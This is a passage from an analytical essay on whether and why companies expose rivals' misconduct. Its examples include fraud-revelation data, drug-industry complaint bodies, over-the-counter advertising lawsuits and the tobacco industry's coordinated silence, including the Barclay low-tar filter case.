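Dyck and colleagues also tested why some groups reveal fraud more often than others. They treated each case as a choice among the ten groups in the table and estimated what affected a group's chance of revealing the fraud. A direct monetary reward raised that chance by 23 percentage points and a possible career benefit by 11.5, while having to work from outside the company lowered it by about 15. The last effect disappeared when they gave large frauds more weight, perhaps because a large enough reward justifies the effort of investigating.

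They coded clients and competitors as having no monetary reward, no career benefit and no inside access. The first of these is doubtful for competitors, since a company may win customers when a rival is disgraced. If competitors do gain this way, their small share in the table counts against the idea that money is enough to bring wrongdoing to light. The test is also limited because, apart from healthcare employees, every member of a group received the same values. The model therefore mostly compares ten shares, and any other difference between the groups could explain the results.

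The comparison between industries is more convincing. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such fraud is common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the 135 others (14%). The difference remained after the economists accounted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. In three successful cases in the sample, the employees received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

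Rewards of this size could attract false accusations, so the economists compared how many of their original 501 shareholder suits failed their tests of seriousness in healthcare and in other industries. In healthcare, 13 of 30 suits failed (43%), compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere (58%). This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because it counts suits by shareholders rather than claims by people seeking the reward.

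Employees who spoke up without a reward often suffered for it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened protection for such employees, but employees' share of revelations fell from 18% to 13% afterwards. The later figure rests on only five cases, so it mainly shows that the protection had no large immediate effect.

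Auditors are the closest parallel to one company exposing another, because an audit firm that reports a client puts its own income at risk. Half of the 16 auditors that revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider revealed the fraud and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. The auditors that revealed a fraud also did not win significantly more new clients.

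Yet the auditors' share of revelations rose from 6% before Sarbanes-Oxley to 24% after it. A new auditing standard had increased their responsibility for finding fraud, the Act made them assess their clients' internal controls, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen had shown the danger of keeping quiet. These changes came so close together that the economists could not tell which one mattered. But all three made it riskier for an auditor to stay silent, and in the model by Kartik, Lee and Suen, that risk is what leads to disclosure. A competitor usually has no comparable duty to report.

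Journalists were the only group that clearly benefited from speaking out without a cash reward. Of the 17 whose careers the economists could follow, none had moved to a lesser job a year later, compared with 12% of colleagues in similar positions. Journalists gain by being first to publish a big story. A competitor's engineers get no such credit, and their employer has to deal with the consequences.

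### Who reports fraud against an employer

Competitors also rarely exposed the wrongdoing in a larger and more recent collection of cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, asked its members about frauds they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, far more than any other method.

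Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21%, anonymous sources 14% and vendors 11%. Competitors gave 2%, which comes to about 20 cases, or less than 1% of the total. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some cases had several informants.

The earlier study put clients and competitors in one category, but ACFE counted them separately, and customers outnumbered competitors by about ten to one. At that ratio, competitors would have exposed fewer than one of the seven securities frauds in the merged category. The two kinds of fraud differ too much for the ratio to be reliable, but it gives some reason to suspect that clients exposed most of the seven.

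Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by deliberately misusing one's own employer's resources, so the victim is the employer. If a cashier steals from a shop, a competing shop has little chance of noticing and no commercial reason to warn the owner. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how often companies expose misconduct that a competitor commits for its own benefit.

Some of these frauds give competitors a reason to speak up. Corruption, which includes kickbacks and rigged bids, occurred in 45% of the cases. A supplier that loses a contract because another supplier paid the buyer's purchasing manager has lost money and may well suspect why. It can complain to the manager's employer, which is also a victim and so is willing to listen, as those who hear accusations rarely are. Some of the 20 or so tips from competitors may have come about this way, although ACFE's published figures do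 not link informants to types of fraud.

Investigators chose which cases to submit, and 43% came from the United States and Canada. ACFE does not present them as a full picture of occupational fraud worldwide. A competitor's tip that no certified examiner followed up would not appear in the data.

### What a scandal costs the other companies

Rewards and duties affect what a company gains by speaking up, but it also has to consider what the scandal will do to its own sales. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal hurt the other German car makers. That scandal began with independent tests rather than a competitor's complaint.

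Sales of those makers might have changed in 2015 anyway, for example because of fuel prices or the state of the economy. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period, so that influences common to both cancel out. They combined it with a demand model, which infers from prices and sales how much buyers value different cars. On average, the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on a car from the other German makers by $2,057 and cut those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

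Losses of this size could easily outweigh an accuser's gains. Suppose two similar car makers each sell 100,000 cars a year, and one exposes the other. If the accused company loses half its customers and the accuser loses 34.6% of its own sales, the accuser has to attract 34,600 of the 50,000 departing customers to sell as many cars as before. That is more than two thirds of them, and every other car maker is competing for the same people.

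The estimate comes from one very large scandal, and a smaller one would presumably do less damage to other companies. It also depends on the assumption that sales of German and other cars would have moved in parallel without the scandal. The harm fell on companies that buyers associated with Volkswagen, so a maker from another country probably risks less by accusing a German one. A company also loses nothing extra by speaking if it expects the wrongdoing to come out anyway, because buyers will punish it whoever reveals it.

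A shared reputation gives companies a reason to care about each other's misconduct. A German car maker that learned of Volkswagen's cheating before the public did would have had good reason to press the company to stop, and equally good reason to do so privately. Counts of public accusations would miss that private pressure, whether or not it worked.

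## Complaints and lawsuits between drug companies

European drug makers' trade associations run bodies that rule on complaints about how companies promote medicines. In the UK and Sweden, a company must try to settle privately with a competitor before it may complain. The bodies publish their rulings and count who complained, so outsiders can measure at least part of what competitors do about each other's conduct.

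### From a private letter to a published ruling

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) first issued a code on promoting medicines in 1958, and in 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce it. The Swedish trade association, Lif, has had a code since 1969. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) explain in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom* that the medicines regulators of both countries have delegated much of their legal duty to control drug advertising to these industry bodies.

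A British doctor, patient or employee can complain to the PMCPA directly, but a company must first raise the matter with the company it accuses. The PMCPA's *Intercompany complaints* requires the chief executive or an equivalent to sign or authorise the complaint, and the company to show that senior-level talks failed or that the accused company refused to talk. The complaint may cover only what the companies discussed, and the PMCPA sends any new allegation back to them for discussion.

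A PMCPA manager then decides whether there is a case to answer, usually after asking the accused company for its response. At least two panel members who did not prepare the case rule on both sides' evidence, and the complainant must prove that its allegation is more likely true than not. Either side can appeal to a board on which independent members must outnumber drug company executives. A company that loses must promise to stop and pay a charge for each matter it lost, and the PMCPA publishes the case report. In the worst cases the PMCPA also advertises the breach in the medical press, and the board can order an audit, a corrective statement or a public reprimand.

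A company also pays when its own complaint fails. According to Zetterqvist and colleagues, the UK charge was about €3,600 for each allegation the company failed to prove, so one that made five allegations and proved three would have owed about €7,200. Doctors and patients pay nothing if they lose. The PMCPA advises companies to stick to their strongest argument and cite few clauses. This advice suits a dispute over an advertisement, but it gives a company little reason to report a suspicion it cannot yet prove.

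Swedish companies follow similar steps. A committee called the IGN decides most cases first, and a second committee hears appeals. Under the rules of Lif (2026), a company must first ask its competitor to stop, then wait two weeks before complaining. If the competitor disputes the accusation, the company has a month to take the case to the IGN. The committees can waive the request if the breach is serious or they need to act quickly to prevent further damage.

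In one case, Leo Pharma showed doctors at a Swedish hospital clinic bar charts comparing the yearly cost of Adtralza, its injection for severe eczema, with that of two competing drugs. Almirall, which sells one of those drugs, asked Leo on 24 March to stop. All three drugs carry confidential discounts, so charts based on list prices could not show what hospitals paid. Leo rejected the request three days later, and Almirall complained to the IGN on 24 April, just within the month allowed. The IGN gave Leo credit for disclosing the discounts on its first slide. But the charts left the discounts out and made Adtralza look cheapest, so the IGN found a breach and set a fee of 110,000 kronor.

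If Leo had withdrawn the charts in March, nobody outside the two companies would have needed to know about them. Even after a complaint, the IGN can close a minor case without a fee if the accused company corrects the fault and the complainant withdraws. Final decisions are public, but Lif's rules keep other case documents confidential unless the committee agrees to release them. The UK code does not cover promises that companies make during talks, although breaking one can justify a later complaint.

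Private settlement can end a misleading campaign within days, while a published ruling can take most of a year. But it also hides repeat offenders, because a company that settles privately with five competitors leaves no public record of the disputes.

The PMCPA considered a similar arrangement for complaints about company employees' personal social media posts, under which it would have taken no further action if the company had the post removed within 48 hours. It rejected the idea partly because employees might post more freely if they no longer feared a published case (PMCPA, 2026). The same objection applies to talks between companies, which the rules still require.

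The UK system is also limited because companies join voluntarily. A company can currently leave while a complaint against it is open, and the case then passes to the government regulator, which may cause a delay. In August 2026 the PMCPA proposed holding companies liable for complaints it received before they left. It also proposed a general two-year limit on complaints, with exceptions for matters such as patient safety. Time spent in talks between companies would not count towards the limit.

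### How often companies complain

Zetterqvist and colleagues collected every complaint that the two systems registered from 2004 to 2012. Companies filed roughly a quarter of the complaints in each country. More recent figures from the UK and Switzerland differ widely.

| | UK, 2004–2012 | Sweden, 2004–2012 | UK, 2025 | Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints or cases | 933 | 916 | 262 | 79 |
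| Brought by companies against competitors | 243 (26%) | 255 (28%) | 10 (4%) | 31 (39%) |
| Average per year from companies | 27 | 28 | 10 | 31 |
| Cases with a breach | 597 | 536 | 54 by May 2026 | 74 corrected or admitted |

The UK total for 2025 includes 70 complaints that had nothing to do with drug companies, many of them about clinics or online influencers. The PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025* gives a fairer comparison by listing the sources of the 100 cases that went ahead. People who described themselves as health professionals brought 61, members of the public 12 and rival companies 9. Rivals brought 5 such cases in 2024 and 2 in 2023.

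UK drug companies complain about each other much less than they did in 2004–2012, though complaints have risen since 2023. They may be behaving better or settling more disputes in private. Some may also have stopped complaining because the system is slow; the PMCPA began 2025 with 155 open cases. The PMCPA's count of complaints cannot show which explanation is right, because it leaves out disputes settled in private.

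From 2023 to 2025, UK drug companies reported themselves in 17 cases and each other in 16. According to Zetterqvist and colleagues, the PMCPA halved the charge for a company that admitted a breach voluntarily, which is a mild version of the leniency that cartel members receive. Self-reporting also avoids a quarrel with a competitor.

The penalties are small. Between 2009 and 2012 they totaled an average of €765,000 a year in the UK and €447,000 in Sweden, or 0.0051% and 0.014% of drug sales. A company that complains about a competitor therefore gains little from the penalty itself, but it gains if the ruling stops a claim that was drawing away its customers or if the publicity embarrasses the competitor.

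The rules in both countries required the bodies to look for breaches themselves as well as respond to complaints. The Swedish examiner opened 430 cases this way, or 47% of its total, while the British PMCPA opened two, or 0.2%. Swedish companies had to send in copies of their promotional material, while British companies had to do so only on request.

Sweden's paid examiner opened far more cases than companies brought, which suggests that competitors were not reporting most of the breaches they saw. Some of the examiner's cases were probably formal faults that no competitor would bother to report, but monitoring also led to 44 of the 101 cases that the Swedish bodies treated as most serious. Monitoring has since become more important. EFPIA (2025), the European federation of drug industry associations, reports that monitoring accounted for 62.5% of Swedish cases in 2024 and that the IGN found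 breaches in 34 of the 68 cases it examined that year.

Some other countries recorded almost nothing that year. EFPIA lists no complaints in Slovenia, one in Austria and three cases in Spain, two of which came from companies. It lists no cases in Belgium, which has more people than Sweden. Sweden probably records more breaches because somebody there is paid to look for them, though national procedures differ and Belgian drug makers may be unusually careful.

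Zetterqvist and colleagues warn that their figures probably understate misconduct, because the bodies cannot count violations that nobody detects.

### Danger or advertising claims

Swiss companies are the most active complainants in the table. Competitors brought 31 of the 79 Swiss cases in 2025, up from 29 of 100 in 2024. scienceindustries' *Pharma Code and Pharma Cooperation Code in 2025*, an annual report by the body that enforces the Swiss code, classed none of the cases in either year as potentially hazardous to health.

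Most of the violations were in the wording of advertisements. The Swiss body counted 51 for unsupported claims or wrongly cited references, 34 for failing to tell doctors that they could ask for the references, 14 for unjustified superlatives or comparisons, and 3 for promoting drugs or uses that the regulator had not yet approved. The average case took 5.8 days. The body acts mainly as a mediator, and it also learned of 10 disputes that companies had settled between themselves. It does not publish a separate list of what competitors complained about, so some of their complaints may have been more serious than the average. But none can have involved a health hazard, unless it was among the settled disputes.

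These bodies' codes cover advertising, sales visits, gifts and hospitality. The bodies were not designed to find dangerous drugs, and a company that learned of an undisclosed side effect would normally go to the medicines regulator. Dangerous promotion can still break the codes, for example when a salesperson recommends a drug for patients in whom nobody has tested it. Zetterqvist and colleagues examined 40 serious violations involving diabetes and urology drugs and found misleading claims in 23 and promotion for unapproved uses in 2.

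Three recent British cases between Pfizer and Sanofi come closest to a complaint about public health. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) can put newborns in hospital. The UK's national programme protects them by vaccinating their mothers during pregnancy with Pfizer's Abrysvo. Sanofi sells Beyfortus, an antibody that doctors inject into the baby instead. PMCPA's *Pfizer v Sanofi* (2026) concerned an interview that a Sanofi executive gave to a Sunday newspaper. Pfizer alleged that the article promoted Beyfortus to the public, made misleading claims and disparaged Pfizer's vaccine.

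The two companies first held talks, as the rules require. According to Pfizer's account in a PMCPA case document, at their last talks on 19 February 2025, Sanofi would not promise that no more such articles would appear. Pfizer complained to the PMCPA in March and asked it to have Sanofi stop while the panel considered the case. The PMCPA published its report on the case about 11 months later, in February 2026. Its annual report lists no case received in 2025 in which it had required a company to suspend material.

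Pfizer later complained about two more news stories and a Sanofi press release. The PMCPA's report on the press release (2026) lists allegations that Sanofi had undermined a national immunisation programme and put public health at risk. According to the PMCPA's *Advert* (2026), the panel found that Sanofi had made a misleading comparison and a claim it could not support, disparaged another company's medicine and advertised a prescription drug to the public. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi reprimanded for disparaging Pfizer’s RSV vaccine* reports that Sanofi was found to have discredited the industry in all three cases.

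Pregnant women who read that the vaccine worked poorly might have refused it, so Pfizer was probably right that patients could be harmed. But each refusal would also have lost Pfizer a sale. The cases do not show whether Pfizer would have spent a year contesting a misleading claim that hurt patients but did not affect its own sales. Pfizer's listed allegations did not include a claim that Beyfortus was unsafe.

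Almirall found out about Leo's charts through its sales representatives. They kept meeting dermatologists who thought Adtralza was the cheapest option and who cited the charts when asked why. Sales representatives hear every week what other companies have told the same doctors, but doctors cannot tell them what is in a competitor's unpublished trial results.

### Painkillers and mouthwash in court

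The US Supreme Court had this kind of knowledge in mind in the POM Wonderful case, when it contrasted competitors with the FDA, which does not follow the market from day to day. POM still lost the case in 2016, when a jury sided with Coca-Cola.

Makers of non-prescription medicines had been suing each other over advertising for decades by then. In the 1980s American Home Products sold the painkillers Anacin (aspirin) and Advil (ibuprofen), and Johnson & Johnson sold Tylenol (acetaminophen, or paracetamol). The two companies fought repeatedly in the federal courts in New York over which could call its painkiller safer. The judge in a 1987 case remarked that small nations had fought for their survival with fewer resources than the two companies were using against each other.

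One of these disputes concerned advertisements that likened Advil to Tylenol in its effect on the stomach. Ibuprofen, the drug in Advil, can irritate the stomach and cause bleeding, and acetaminophen, the drug in Tylenol, is generally gentler. Tylenol's maker, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary McNeil, sued and won an order against the comparison, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1988.

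This dispute over a real hazard fits the conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expect interested parties to bring out evidence. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach and acetaminophen can damage the liver in overdose, so each company gained when the public learned about the risks of the other's drug. But the lawsuit could change only what American Home claimed in its advertisements, and it left the warnings on the packet to the FDA. If American Home had advertised Advil without mentioning the stomach, McNeil would have had much less to sue over.

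The dispute over Listerine, a mouthwash that Pfizer then owned, began in 2004. Pfizer advertised it as clinically proven to be as effective as floss against plaque and gum inflammation between the teeth. One commercial showed a bottle of Listerine balanced on a scale against a container of floss. McNeil-PPC, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that sold the leading floss, sued under the Lanham Act.

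Pfizer relied on two clinical trials to support its advertising claim about Listerine, and McNeil-PPC challenged what they could prove. The trials had enrolled people with mild to moderate gum inflammation, so they did not show how Listerine worked in people with serious gum disease. Plaque in the people assigned to floss also fell by less than proper flossing should achieve, which showed that the trials had compared Listerine with poor flossing. In January 2005 Judge Denny Chin of the federal court in New York ruled that the claim was false. He also found that the advertisements misled viewers into thinking that Listerine could replace floss, and he ordered Pfizer to stop making the claim.

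Chin wrote that the advertising posed a public health risk because it could undermine dentists' efforts to persuade people to floss. The competitor that challenged it had therefore done something useful for the public. It knew the product, had the money to critique two published trials in detail and got an order within months of the campaign. It was also defending its own floss sales, and nobody would have expected it to pay for such a case otherwise. Johnson & Johnson bought Listerine with the rest of Pfizer's consumer business in 2006, and the company that had exposed the claim then had no reason to attack the mouthwash.

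### Weight-loss drugs and the pharmacies that copied them

Danger and lost sales are more closely linked in suits over weight-loss drugs. US pharmacies may compound drugs (mix them to order), and the FDA does not approve the compounded versions. When Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly could not make enough semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients of their weight-loss injections, pharmacies were allowed to sell copies on a large scale. The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, which removed the main legal basis for selling these copies.

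Both manufacturers began suing clinics, pharmacies and online sellers in 2023, and Novo Nordisk had brought more than 100 suits by August 2025. The manufacturers accused sellers of misleading patients into thinking the copies were approved or had gone through the same trials as the originals, and warned of impurities and wrong doses. Regulators shared some of these concerns, since the FDA had received reports of patients who needed hospital treatment after overdosing on compounded semaglutide.

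The manufacturers could buy the copies and test them, whereas a competitor's hazards are usually difficult to see from outside. They also had little reason to fear damage to a shared reputation, because they could present the copies as a different and inferior product. And each copy sold was potentially a lost sale. Competitors probably report hazards most reliably when those hazards take customers from a well-funded company. But as with the safety standards in Salop and Scheffman's model, the manufacturers would have had the same commercial reason to sue if every copy had been pure.

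### When competitors left it to others

Novo Nordisk was itself accused in one of the most serious cases in the UK system. In March 2023 the ABPI suspended it from membership for two years because it had paid for weight-management training for pharmacists that promoted its drug Saxenda without making its role clear enough. The complaint came from a health professional who had seen the course advertised on LinkedIn.

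Other drug makers could have seen the same advertisement, but few had a reason to complain. Saxenda was then the only drug of its kind licensed for weight loss in the UK, so no direct competitor was losing sales to it. The manufacturers now competing in this market would have more to gain from a similar complaint.

American opioid makers competed directly, but they shared an interest in keeping doctors from worrying about addiction. Purdue Pharma told doctors that its painkiller OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids, and in 2007 federal prosecutors won a guilty plea from an affiliated company for misbranding the drug. A competing opioid maker could have challenged Purdue's claim, but asking how many patients became addicted to OxyContin would have led doctors to ask the same about its own pills.

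Several opioid makers also worked together through the Pain Care Forum, a group of drug companies and patient organisations that met regularly to coordinate policy on pain treatment. In 2016 the Associated Press and the Center for Public Integrity reported that the forum's participants had spent more than $880 million on lobbying and political donations between 2006 and 2015. That total covers every issue they lobbied on, so it overstates what they spent on opioids.

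Joint lobbying does not prove that the companies agreed to hide the risk of addiction. They may not have needed an agreement, because each sold more as long as doctors believed opioids were safe for long-term pain. McNeil could attack Advil's effect on the stomach because Tylenol did not share it, but every opioid carried a risk of addiction.

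## Tobacco companies: one complaint and decades of agreed silence

Cigarette makers, like the opioid companies, sold products that shared a hazard, and their own files, which came out in lawsuits, show that they agreed not to compete over it. The US government brought the largest of these lawsuits in 1999. Federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the ways the government alleged. An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009.

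The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, filed during the appeal, quotes many of the documents behind the case. The brief is one side's argument, but most of its quotations come from the industry's own papers.

### The agreement of 1953

In 1953 newspapers widely reported research in which cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. That December the heads of the major US manufacturers met in New York to plan a joint public relations campaign. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. They promised to safeguard smokers' health, to support disinterested research and to tell the public what it found. Liggett was the only one of the six big manufacturers that did not sign.

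According to a document from the start of the campaign that the Justice Department quotes, the companies also promised each other that none would claim that special filters, extra length or anything else made its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". A company that kept this promise had little to gain from developing a less dangerous cigarette, or from showing that a competitor's was worse.

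The manufacturers paid for the promised research through a joint body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Its scientific board supported almost no projects directly related to smoking and lung cancer, so the companies could keep calling the cause of cancer an open question. Industry lawyers also chose studies through a fund that bypassed the board. The companies put more than $18 million into this fund between 1966 and 1990.

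They also seem to have had an understanding that none would run biological experiments on smoke in its own laboratories. The evidence includes a Philip Morris memo of November 1968, which Jeffrey Harris, an economist and physician, examined as a government witness in *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D*. The memo mentioned a gentlemen's agreement and argued that Philip Morris needed its own biological research, partly because other companies appeared to be doing such work. Companies could break this understanding without ending the public silence if they kept their results to themselves.

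### What kept the companies in line

The manufacturers coordinated their public statements through a trade association, the Tobacco Institute. They paid it more than $600 million between 1958 and 1999, including about $250 million from Philip Morris and about $6 million from Liggett. The companies' chief executives sat on one of the Institute's committees and their general counsels on another. The executives' committee warned that if companies followed their own interest, particularly in advertising, "obvious vulnerability would be the result". The Institute also ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge", whose dean asked employees questions about smoking and health and suggested better answers.

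The fear of lawsuits probably mattered more than the training. If one company admitted that smoking caused cancer, smokers could use the admission against all of them in court. Executives had similar worries abroad. In 1976 the chairman of the British company Imperial Tobacco proposed a meeting of the heads of the large international manufacturers, who planned an agreement to make no voluntary concessions beyond a certain point. They feared that opponents could otherwise pick off companies or countries "one by one".

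The industry was also stable and dominated by a few companies. Harris wrote in 1987 that the top four US manufacturers held 87% of the market in 1982. When Congress raised the cigarette tax by 8 cents a pack, the manufacturers raised their wholesale price by 16 cents. Harris thought the tax had let them coordinate prices without talking to each other. Companies that expect to face the same few competitors for decades have the most to lose from retaliation.

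The companies still fought hard over money. In the 1980s Liggett sued Brown & Williamson, accusing it of selling generic cigarettes below cost to force up the price of Liggett's generics. Liggett, by then renamed Brooke Group, took the case to the Supreme Court with its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1992) and lost in 1993. During those years of litigation over prices, it stayed silent about cancer along with the rest of the industry.

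### How Liggett broke away

Liggett once had a commercial reason to break that silence. In the 1970s its scientists developed an experimental cigarette, the XA, that caused far fewer tumours in mice. Liggett's board heard a presentation on the project in January 1979, but the company never sold the cigarette.

The reason Liggett dropped the XA is disputed. Media Awareness Project's *Trial May Shed Light On Demise Of 'Safer' Cigarette*, a reposted press report, describes notes of a meeting at which a Liggett lawyer named Meyer predicted that other tobacco companies would see the XA as "a catastrophic event". Meyer also represented Liggett on the committee where the industry's lawyers planned strategy, so he was well placed to guess the other companies' reaction. But the notes do not show that anyone had threatened Liggett. The government claimed that the manufacturers had suppressed less hazardous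 cigarettes, and a 2004 opinion by Kessler dealt with their attempt to have that claim thrown out before trial. Liggett also had its own reason to drop the XA, since advertising a safer cigarette would have amounted to admitting that its other brands were dangerous.

In March 1996 Liggett became the first cigarette maker to settle a lawsuit over smoking and health. The plaintiffs in the case, *Castano*, wanted to sue all the main manufacturers on behalf of addicted smokers. In the settlement, reproduced in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Admission by Liggett*, Liggett agreed to support programmes to help people stop smoking. It also settled with several states that were suing over the cost of treating smokers. In March 1997 it signed a second agreement, with a larger group of states, and admitted that smoking causes cancer, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry had targeted children.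 No tobacco company had publicly admitted any of this before.

Liggett had about 2% of the market and was in financial trouble, so a single large verdict could have ruined it, while a fall in cigarette sales would have cost its competitors far more. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, may also have been motivated by his campaign to force changes at RJR Nabisco, the parent company of R.J. Reynolds. The *Castano* settlement also covered future affiliates, so a company that merged with Liggett might have shared its protection.

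The states' offer worked much like leniency for cartel members. They dropped their suits against Liggett in return for its help collecting evidence against its larger rivals. Liggett had to waive the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, which allowed Meyer to testify. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reports that in the federal case, Kessler exempted Liggett from her order that made the other companies run corrective advertisements and stop using words such as "light" and "low tar". The exemption probably spared Liggett little, though, since the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the sanctions as minor and noted that an appeals court had limited what she could impose.

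Liggett made these admissions 43 years after the Frank Statement, when lawsuits had made silence expensive. It traded information for protection and did not expect to win customers.

### A cigarette that cheated the test machine

The agreement still allowed companies to compete over the danger without naming it. The FTC tested cigarettes on a smoking machine and published each brand's tar content. Under a voluntary agreement of 1970, manufacturers printed these figures in their advertisements. Smokers generally assumed that a low figure meant less risk (Gesell, 1983, *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*), and companies promoted brands with low figures.

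In 1980 Brown & Williamson, a US company in the British American Tobacco (BAT) group, began test sales of Barclay, a king-size cigarette rated at 1 mg of tar. It spent $150 million on the launch, the most expensive in the industry's history. In *An extremely compensatible cigarette by design*, Kozlowski, Dreschel and colleagues (2005) used about 1,200 internal documents to reconstruct what the company and its competitors knew.

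Most low-tar cigarettes have tiny holes in the paper around the filter. Air enters through the holes and mixes with the smoke, so each puff contains less tar. Barclay's filter had four grooves along its sides that carried the air to the smoker's mouth separately from the smoke. The test machine held the cigarette so gently that the grooves stayed open. A smoker's lips closed them, which cut off some of the air, so each puff contained more smoke.

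R.R. Johnson, who invented Barclay's filter, told five colleagues in December 1978 that the cigarette seemed to give low readings on the machine but deliver much more to people, and suggested that the filter's grooves might be collapsing. In April 1980 he described a version reinforced with tape, which he could not collapse with his hardest puff, but Kozlowski and colleagues found no evidence that Barclay used it. In March 1980, Brown & Williamson's research director had proposed a plan to adjust the product in case it was "excessively criticized". The company apparently expected complaints and decided to wait for them before making changes.

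Its competitors bought Barclay as soon as it reached the shops and took it apart, as they did with every new cigarette.

| Company | Report in 1980 | What its staff found |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | 10 September | Holders that pressed harder on the filter substantially raised the machine's reading |
| Philip Morris | 16 September | Smokers' lips closed the grooves and increased the tar |
| Lorillard | 22 September | The filter generally collapsed when people smoked the cigarette |
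| American Tobacco | 14 October | Lips dampened the filter and tended to close the grooves |

Kozlowski had advised the FTC on Barclay and one of his co-authors had worked on the case as an FTC lawyer, so they were not neutral. But their claim that the competitors understood the problem rests on dated laboratory reports, which are hard to interpret any other way.

None of the four companies went to the public first. On 7 September Philip Morris's general counsel, Thomas Ahrensfeld, telephoned Ernest Pepples at Brown & Williamson to discuss why Barclay satisfied smokers more than other 1 mg cigarettes. Ahrensfeld said his technical staff had worked out a reason. Brown & Williamson answered such questions with a theory that air and smoke swirled together in the mouth and gave a stronger taste. A BAT technician wrote years later that he had never accepted this theory.

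Philip Morris was meanwhile trying to copy the filter. By the end of September its staff were working on a process to "duplicate or simulate the Barclay effect", under the name Project Grow. R.J. Reynolds and American Tobacco considered making their own versions, and Reynolds thought it might already hold a suitable patent. This behavior fits Shleifer's argument that competitors copy profitable misconduct well, but Kozlowski and colleagues found no evidence that any of the imitations went on sale.

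### What the complaint achieved

Reynolds had two reasons to complain. Barclay took more than 1% of the US market in early 1981, and Reynolds expected some of those smokers to come from its own brands. Its staff also feared for the industry's standing with governments and doctors. They warned in one document that an opponent of tobacco would accuse Barclay of misleading the public and blame the whole industry "for its inaction". Companies that share a reputation usually have a reason to keep quiet about each other, but Reynolds expected the deception to come out anyway.

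The FTC began an informal investigation in June 1981. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute it to Reynolds's complaint, while Gesell, the federal judge who later heard the FTC's case, wrote that both Reynolds and Philip Morris had complained. The agency collected studies from Brown & Williamson and its competitors and sent them to outside experts.

The best evidence came from the competitors. A laboratory hired by Philip Morris had people puff on several brands, with and without a protective tip that kept their lips off the filter. Without the tip, the share of outside air in Barclay's smoke fell by about a third but barely changed for the other brands. In a similar test by Reynolds, Barclay lost almost half its ventilation, while Reynolds's own brand, Now, lost none. Brown & Williamson presented no tests of this kind.

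In June 1982 the FTC concluded that its machine could not measure Barclay accurately, and that 3 to 7 mg of tar was a better estimate than 1 mg. Brown & Williamson sued the same day and won an order that stopped the agency from publishing its conclusion until April 1983. The company then advertised Barclay as 1 mg by its own method. In October 1983 Judge Gesell banned the 1 mg claim, more than three years after the competitors' laboratories had explained the trick. He let the company keep the slogan "99% tar free", which was true of any cigarette with about 5 mg of tar or less.

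The competitors, Reynolds and Philip Morris, resisted demands for their documents and handed over only research on Barclay. Gesell accepted their laboratory tests but gave little weight to their surveys of smokers, because he had reason to believe that they had released only selected parts. The case came close to Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which interested parties can hide evidence but not falsify it.

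Brown & Williamson changed the filter in 1986, and the FTC allowed a rating of 3 mg. By 1990 Barclay's market share had fallen from a peak of 1.2% to below 0.3%. The complaint stopped a deception, but the FTC and the courts took years to act on evidence that laboratories had produced in weeks.

### Why the complaint went no further

Barclay was an extreme case of a problem that affected all the competitors' low-tar brands. Smokers who want a certain amount of nicotine take bigger or more frequent puffs, or cover the air holes with their lips or fingers, and so get more tar than the machine measures, which researchers call compensation. The competitors' tests could not reveal it because the apparatus enclosed the air holes on every brand to measure the air, so the tests isolated the defect that only Barclay had.

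Brown & Williamson pointed this out, since its best defence was that the whole rating system misled smokers. Its consultant Gio Gori had measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in 800 smokers. Cotinine levels in their blood differed by only 30 to 40% between cigarettes whose official nicotine ratings differed sevenfold. If the stronger cigarette gives 35% more nicotine, a smoker who switches to the weaker one cuts their intake by about a quarter, rather than the 86% implied by the ratings.

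Gesell was not persuaded. An FTC expert told him that even a 30 to 40% difference could account for 100,000 early deaths a year, and Gesell concluded that the ratings still gave smokers useful information. Later evidence supported Brown & Williamson's general point, though not its defence of its own cigarette. Harris reported in 2004 that smokers of low-tar and very low-tar cigarettes had about the same lung cancer risk as smokers of ordinary medium-tar filter cigarettes. The accused company had therefore told the court about a larger deception than the one in the complaint, but only to defend itself, and the industry's ratings remained in use.

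The dispute continued abroad in 1983, when Philip Morris's Dutch company advertised that smokers who slightly squeezed Barclay's filter with their lips took in six times as much tar and nicotine as the packet stated. The chairman of BAT Industries, the group's parent company, complained to Philip Morris's chief executive in New York that this "made a mockery of industry co-operation on smoking and health issues". The same day, he suspended BAT's cooperation with INFOTAB, the industry's international information body.

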